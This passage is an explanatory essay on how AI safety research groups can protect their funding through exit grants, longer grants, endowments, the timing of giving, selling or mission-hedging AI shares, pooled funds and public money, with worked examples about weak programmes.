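Faster grants reduce the need for reserves. If the search took three months, the example group would lose only $525,000. Lightcone Commons, which combines several donors' money, hopes to hold a funding round every month and reach decisions in two or three weeks. SFF also lets about 40 people approve quick grants. Their combined budget is about $20 million, up from $4 million when the scheme started. Each person has $400,000–500,000, which would cover the example group's losses for less than three months.

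A departing funder could also pay an exit grant large enough to cover the search. If it supported ten groups like this one and dropped one a year, exit grants would cost about $1.6 million a year. Giving all ten groups enough reserves for a nine-month search would tie up nearly $16 million. But exit grants are useless if the funder goes bankrupt, as FTX did.

### How long grants last

Long grants give a group more time without making it hold cash. Manifund's bulletin and Coefficient's own announcements show a wide range of lengths:

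| Funder | Grant | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $28.7 million to FAR.AI, $25.6 million to BlueDot | 3 years |
| Coefficient Giving | Over $70 million to Redwood Research | 2 years |
| Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and partners | Up to $1 million for research on groups of AI systems | 1–2 years |
| DARPA and the National Science Foundation | About $1.5 million for university research | 1 year |
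| BlueDot | $20,000–200,000 to start a project | 6–12 months |

None of these lasts as long as a standard NIH grant, which runs for four or five years. The longest commitment in the bulletin is Jan Beckers's promise of €50 million over three to seven years to his own GTR AI Safety Fund, but the fund does not publish the length of its grants.

A three-year grant is less secure than it appears. If the funder decides on renewal only when the grant ends, the group spends the last nine months with too little guaranteed money to cover a nine-month search. That is 25% of the time, compared with 38% on two-year grants and 75% on one-year grants. The funder could prevent this by deciding nine months before the grant ends, but it would then have seen less of the group's work.

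Longer grants don't necessarily mean more funders. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, SFF and others had committed funding to it in 2025. But Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI* records a single Coefficient grant of $28.675 million that September. Nearly all of the money therefore seems to have come from Coefficient, and FAR.AI might struggle to replace that funding in 2028.

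### Endowments

An endowment is a sum that a group invests permanently, spending only part of the return. If the group can withdraw 4% a year without shrinking the fund's real value, it needs 25 times its yearly budget:

$3 million ÷ 0.04 = $75 million

A $75 million endowment would free the group from donors entirely, but that is a very large sum for a group of this size. Coefficient's $160 million grant to Resolution, its largest ever for AI safety, would be enough to endow only two such groups. An endowment would also have to avoid AI shares to be of much use, because if it lost half its value, a 4% withdrawal would cover only half the group's budget.

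The main objection is that the money would arrive too late. If AI transforms society in five years, the endowed group will have spent $15 million and will still have $75 million, which could have paid for five such groups over those five years. A compromise is to plan to spend down the fund. At the same 4% return, about $25 million would pay for ten years of the group's work.

People who think powerful AI is close disagree about when to spend, though few of them would want a permanent endowment. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson argue that donors should invest now and spend most of their money during a period they expect, when AI systems rapidly speed up progress, including progress in AI itself. By then, investments might have grown 10 to 100 times, and AI could do research that now depends on people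 who are hard to hire. MacAskill and Davidson recognise that donors' values may change during the wait, and suggest irrevocably giving the money to an independent foundation. MacAskill also worries that donors may need years of practice to give well, and that AI labour could not replace this practice.

Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* recommends that a large donor give away 30–50% of the budget by the end of 2029, compared with the 5% it attributes to a draft by MacAskill. It points out that most future donors already own AI shares, so their wealth will grow too. A donor who gives $1 billion this year might provide half of the field's philanthropic money. If the donor invested that sum instead and it grew tenfold, as everyone else's money did, it might make up only 1% of a trillion dollars a year. The example is deliberately extreme, but the argument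 requires only that other donors' giving grow faster than the investment. Jeff Kaufman wrote in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025) that he had considered dipping into his savings for the same reason.

Giving now also creates organisations that can use more money later, and it helps donors learn what works. In the discussion of *Contra MacAskill*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called investing in AI to give later "a really bad bet", because he expected that by then humanity would either have lost or have plenty of money. Another commenter said that waiting makes more sense for someone who thinks that survival is fairly likely but that the quality of the future could vary enormously. Alignment research is mostly about avoiding disaster, so the case for spending soon is stronger, which favours multi-year grants over permanent endowments.

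### Selling AI shares early

*Most donors get risk wrong* (Lewars, 2026) argues that many donors risk their entire fortune on one company but support only the safest charities, and that they should take less risk with their investments and more with their giving. A donor who sells half of an AI shareholding and keeps the proceeds in cash loses 25% instead of 50% if the shares halve, but gains only 50% instead of 100% if they double.

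Selling early has so far had a high cost. In April 2026 Anthropic's employees could sell some of their shares, but they offered fewer than buyers wanted. The company's value then rose to $965 billion, and to about $1.5 trillion when it listed in November. Lewars accepts that selling could mean less philanthropy in total. But he cites the finance researcher Hendrik Bessembinder, who studied about 26,000 American shares going back to 1926 and found that most did worse than short-term government debt, and that only 4% of companies accounted for the market's entire net gain.

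Donors could also trade risks with one another. In Manifund's *Proposal Anthropic equity swap*, an Anthropic employee who cannot yet sell their shares trades them for cash from an outside donor who wants a stake in the company. The employee can give the cash to a charity immediately. Manifund noted in April 2025 that Anthropic wasn't very interested. The swap would bring money forward only if the outside donor would otherwise have kept the cash, and just as much future giving would still depend on Anthropic's share price.

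### Holding AI shares on purpose

The main argument for keeping AI shares is mission hedging, which Roth Tran introduced in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2019). The American Economic Association illustrates it with an anti-smoking foundation that buys shares in a tobacco company. If the company does well, the foundation has more money to fight it, and if the company goes out of business, the foundation no longer needs the money.

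Suppose an AI safety donor has $100 million, and fast and slow progress in AI are equally likely. AI shares rise by half if progress is fast and fall by half if it is slow, while cash keeps its value. If a dollar does twice as much good when progress is fast, cash produces an average of 150 units of good:

½ × 100 × 2 + ½ × 100 × 1 = 150

AI shares produce more, although the average amount of money is the same:

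½ × 150 × 2 + ½ × 50 × 1 = 175

The result reverses if money is needed most after a crash. If a dollar does twice as much good when the shares fall, holding them produces only 125 units. Lewars expects this to happen, and thinks that only the few donors who had already sold their shares could then help.

The strategy therefore depends on how closely AI shares follow the danger from AI. Dickens (2022), in *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress*, estimated that a simple portfolio of AI shares would have a correlation of at most 0.3 with AI progress, where 1 is a perfect match. Semiconductor shares had a correlation of 0.17 with AI test scores, about the same as the American market as a whole (0.15). In most of the cases he tried, ordinary diversified investments did better. His data predate the first sale of shares to the public by a leading AI developer as a separate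 company, so the link may be stronger now, although this autumn's falls had little to do with how dangerous AI is.

*A preliminary model of mission-correlated investing* points out that Roth Tran's result justifies holding some hedging shares but does not establish how many. Anthropic's own shares may also be a poor hedge for employees who think it is the most careful company, because they would be richest if Anthropic won the race, the outcome they consider safest.

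Jaan Tallinn defends investing in AI and spending the proceeds on safety, partly because his donations matter more if AI advances quickly. He admits the policy works badly if powerful AI arrives very soon, because he cannot quickly sell his stakes in private companies. A donor who wants to hedge against this could first set aside enough cash to cover existing commitments. Lewars advises donors to work out how much they can securely promise over two years.

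### Pooled funds and public money

A fund with many donors can survive the loss of any one of them. Astralis, a British foundation with a Swedish sister organisation, has well over a dozen donors in several countries, and none dominates. If a fund had 14 equal donors, each with an independent 10% chance of leaving in a given year, its chance of losing at least half of them that year would be about 1 in 5,500. A group with only one such donor would have a 10% chance of losing all its funding.

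The protection is much weaker if all the donors own AI shares. Astralis reduces this risk by refusing money from AI companies, though its donors may still own AI shares. Most alignment researchers cannot rely on Astralis, because it takes no unsolicited applications and concentrates on international cooperation and on building safety and governance expertise in Asia and Europe.

Pooling adds costs too. Lightcone Commons charges donors 5% on top of their grants, with 3% going to the platform and 2% to the people who evaluate applications. A pooled fund can also close while its donors are still willing to give, as the Long-Term Future Fund did when its managers left.

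Public money depends less directly on the price of AI shares, although tax revenue also falls in a crash. The UK's Alignment Project and the American university awards could support work that no donor or company wants to fund. But government programmes can be cancelled for political reasons, as the Super Collider was, and the American awards last only a year. CERN's members reduced the political risks by sharing costs and making long commitments, which the Alignment Project's partners have not done.

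### Protecting weak programmes

Every arrangement that protects good research from an impatient funder also protects research that should be cancelled. If a funder commits to giving ten groups $3 million a year each for five years, and three are clearly failing after two years, it will spend another $27 million on those three. That money could have supported three better groups for the remaining three years.

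Lewars thinks donors are already too slow to stop funding work that is failing. Venture investors drop failing companies quickly because they can see from prices when something is wrong. A donor gets no such signal without careful monitoring, and ending a grant means admitting a mistake and letting down people the donor may like. Lewars cites figures showing that about two-thirds of venture investments return less than they cost. If alignment ideas fail as often, most long grants will go to ideas that don't work.

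He advises donors to define success and failure before they start. A long grant could then let the funder stop early if the research fails agreed tests, but not if the funder's priorities change. The tests would have to allow for surprises, since a theory can miss its first target and still lead to useful results. Vague tests are also risky, as they were for DARPA's speech programme in the 1970s.
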